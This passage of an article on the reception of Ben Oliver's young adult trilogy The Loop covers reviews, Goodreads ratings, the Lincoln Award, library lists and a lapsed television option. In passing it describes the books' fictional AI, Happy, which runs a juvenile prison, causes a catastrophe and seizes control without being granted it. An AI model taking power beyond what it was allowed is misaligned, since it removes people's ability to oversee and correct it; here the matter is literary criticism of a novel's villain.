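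Both critics noticed how many threats the book piles up. Mondor mentions the rats too, and remarks that an author who invents hungry tunnel rats has to feed them. She thinks a dystopia should give its readers one shock after another, while Jennings felt pulled in different directions. In *A review by short_goblin69*, a StoryGraph reader partly agreed with Jennings, giving the book 3.75 and wanting more time to breathe and more about what drives certain characters. The same complaint would apply to Happy, the AI behind the disaster, which gets little room to explain itself while rats, a virus, soldiers and a personal enemy compete for Luka's attention.

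Kirkus Reviews was warmest about *The Arc*, calling it "thrilling, thought-provoking, and ultimately deeply satisfying". It praised Oliver for tying the three books together instead of merely extending the plot, and expected readers who had just lived through the pandemic to relate to the treatment of addiction, fear and trauma. Goodreads reviewers were less satisfied with the ending.

### What reviewers made of the AI

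Most professional reviewers had little to say about artificial intelligence. Publishers Weekly doesn't mention it and reads *The Loop* as a story about surveillance and class. Mondor refers only to the computer that runs the prison. Jennings calls AI the "ultimate villain" and sees something of HAL, the sentient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in the book's methods of control, but doesn't ask what Happy wants or why anyone put it in charge.

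Kirkus mostly treats Happy as something for the heroes to take down. It comes closest to discussing ideas in its passing remark about Apple-Moth and in its comment that the characters in *The Arc* "consider what it means to be human", though that describes the characters rather than the machine.

Reviewers of the first book, *The Loop*, had a decent excuse for not properly discussing Happy's part in the catastrophe, since it comes as a late surprise and they would have spoiled the plot. Reviewers of the sequels didn't have that excuse, because Happy is the known enemy from the start.

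Other readers were more willing to take up the idea. On Goodreads, farahxreads found it "very disturbing" that an AI should advise a government. Screenwise, an app for parents, goes further in its guide to *The Loop*, where one bullet point describes the book as being about what happens when people outsource their justice system and their safety to algorithms. That states the theme more directly than any of the magazines did. The description suits the first book best, because officials there still rely on Happy to run a prison for them. By *The Block*, Happy takes what it wants without anyone handing it over.

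### Ratings

In February 2026, *The Loop* averaged 3.90 out of 5 on Goodreads from 8,429 ratings. *The Block* averaged 4.12 from 3,052, and *The Arc* averaged 4.01 from 1,772. By August, the first book had 8,836 ratings and still averaged 3.9, according to the children's book site Bookroo.

*The Block* has the highest average rating of the three books. But readers who disliked *The Loop* had little reason to continue, and *The Block* has only about 36 ratings for every hundred of the first book's. If one reader in ten gave *The Loop* two stars and stopped there, the rest would have given it 4.11 on average, almost exactly the score of *The Block*. The sequel could therefore have earned its higher rating without being any better.

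The drop to 4.01 for *The Arc* is more informative. Most of its readers had presumably finished the first two volumes and wanted to like the third, yet they rated it a little lower. The ending probably explains some of this. Oliver's later novel *The Kill Factor* (2024), which had to find new readers, was rated 3.77.

### Prizes and reading lists

*The Loop* won the trilogy's main prize, the 2023 Lincoln Award, which Illinois high school students vote on, according to AISLE's *Lincoln Award*, a list of winners from the state's association of school librarians. Schools and libraries nominate books, librarians rank the nominations, and a panel of adults and students settles the final list. Students who have read at least three of the titles can then vote. Individual schools can set a higher minimum, and Grant Community High School's *Abe Lincoln Book Award 2024* requires five.

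*The Loop* beat the nineteen other titles listed in Peoria Public Library's *Lincoln Readers Ballot* (2022), including Angeline Boulley's *Firekeeper's Daughter* and Malinda Lo's *Last Night at the Telegraph Club*. The prize goes to the book with the most votes, which favours books that many students choose to pick up. *The Hunger Games* and *The Maze Runner* had both won it in earlier years.

Librarians also recommended *The Loop* to teenagers who don't like reading. According to the American Library Association's *YALSA names 2021 Quick Picks for Reluctant Young Readers* (2021), the association's young adult division chose 64 titles for these readers from 81 nominations and put *The Loop* in its top ten.

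The American Library Association's *2021 Best Fiction for Young Adults* also includes *The Loop*, and its *2022 Best Fiction for Young Adults* includes the sequel, *The Block*. The 2021 team accepted 85 of 124 nominated books, so a place on that list is a solid recommendation but not a rare honour, and neither novel made its year's top ten. *The Loop* was also on state reading lists in Illinois, Indiana, Texas and Wisconsin, according to TeachingBooks' *State Lists for The Loop*. TeachingBooks' *Book Awards & Distinctions for Ben Oliver* has no entry for *The Arc*.

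### The television option

In February 2019, more than a year before *The Loop* went on sale, Tuchow (2019) reported in *Lime acquires TV rights for The Loop* that Lime Pictures, a British company, had optioned the trilogy as a live-action series. Louise Sutton, who was to lead the project, had relevant experience for filming *The Block*. She had won an Emmy for "USS Callister", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a programmer traps digital copies of his colleagues inside a private simulation.

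Sutton was also one of the few professionals to name AI as a theme. In The Bookseller, she said the novel combined "big conversations such as crime and punishment, and artificial intelligence" with love, friendship and betrayal. Scholastic includes her praise among its six endorsements and introduces her as the producer of *Black Mirror*, but doesn't mention that she was working on an adaptation.

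Oliver was delighted. In a statement in Prolific North's *Lime Pictures options Ben Oliver's The Loop*, he said that Sutton had produced one of his favourite shows and that most of the time he was sure it was all a dream.

No series seems to have followed. An option gives a producer the exclusive right to develop a book for a limited period, and many expire before anything is filmed, so this one has probably lapsed. Jennings calls it a film option, but according to all the trade reports it was for television.

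### The trilogy as fiction about AI

Discussions of AI in fiction occasionally include the books, but often don't mention the AI in them. The University of Illinois' *Robotics and AI Galore*, a blog post from April 2024, recommends eleven young adult novels about robots and artificial intelligence, including *The Loop*. The post's summary of the novel covers the death sentences, the Delays and the missing rain, but not Happy, so it doesn't explain why the book is on the list.

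The American Library Association mentioned "a juvenile prison run by artificial intelligence" in its 2021 note on *The Loop*. In its note on *The Block* a year later, it described Luka as "held prisoner by Happy" but never explained that Happy is a machine. A New Zealand library supplier does list artificial intelligence among its subject headings for *The Block*, along with the ethics of capital punishment.

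Scholars don't appear to have written about the trilogy. Anthem Press has announced an essay collection on AI in children's and young adult literature and film, covering Russian, Chinese and Japanese as well as English-language work. Its description doesn't mention Oliver, but it names few works of any kind, so the omission proves little. The collection's topics include friendship, motherhood, gender, autism and broken robots, and most concern machines that people live with and might love. Happy might not come up because a critic with those interests would find more to discuss in Apple-Moth.

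Karlstad University's *Dangerous technology in children's literature* (2024) gives some idea of how typical Oliver's gloom about technology is. It reports on a doctoral thesis by Jakob Olsson, who studied 249 children's and young adult books from 2000 to 2019. The thesis covers literature in Sweden, so its results may not hold for Britain or the United States, and its sample ends just before *The Loop* came out. Olsson found that stories that treat technology as a problem clearly outnumber positive ones and tend to go to extremes. When social media appears, something bad often happens to a young girl, and when video games appear, someone may be playing too much and want to stop. Olsson points out that adults write these books and tend to pass on warnings about things that make up a large part of young people's lives.

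Oliver partly fits that description, since he is an adult warning teenagers about technology. But Olsson's examples warn young people about their own habits, while in Oliver's trilogy the adults have come to depend on a machine and let it run a prison for children. The teenagers do rather well with technology, using 21st-century gadgets and a talking toy to hide from Happy.
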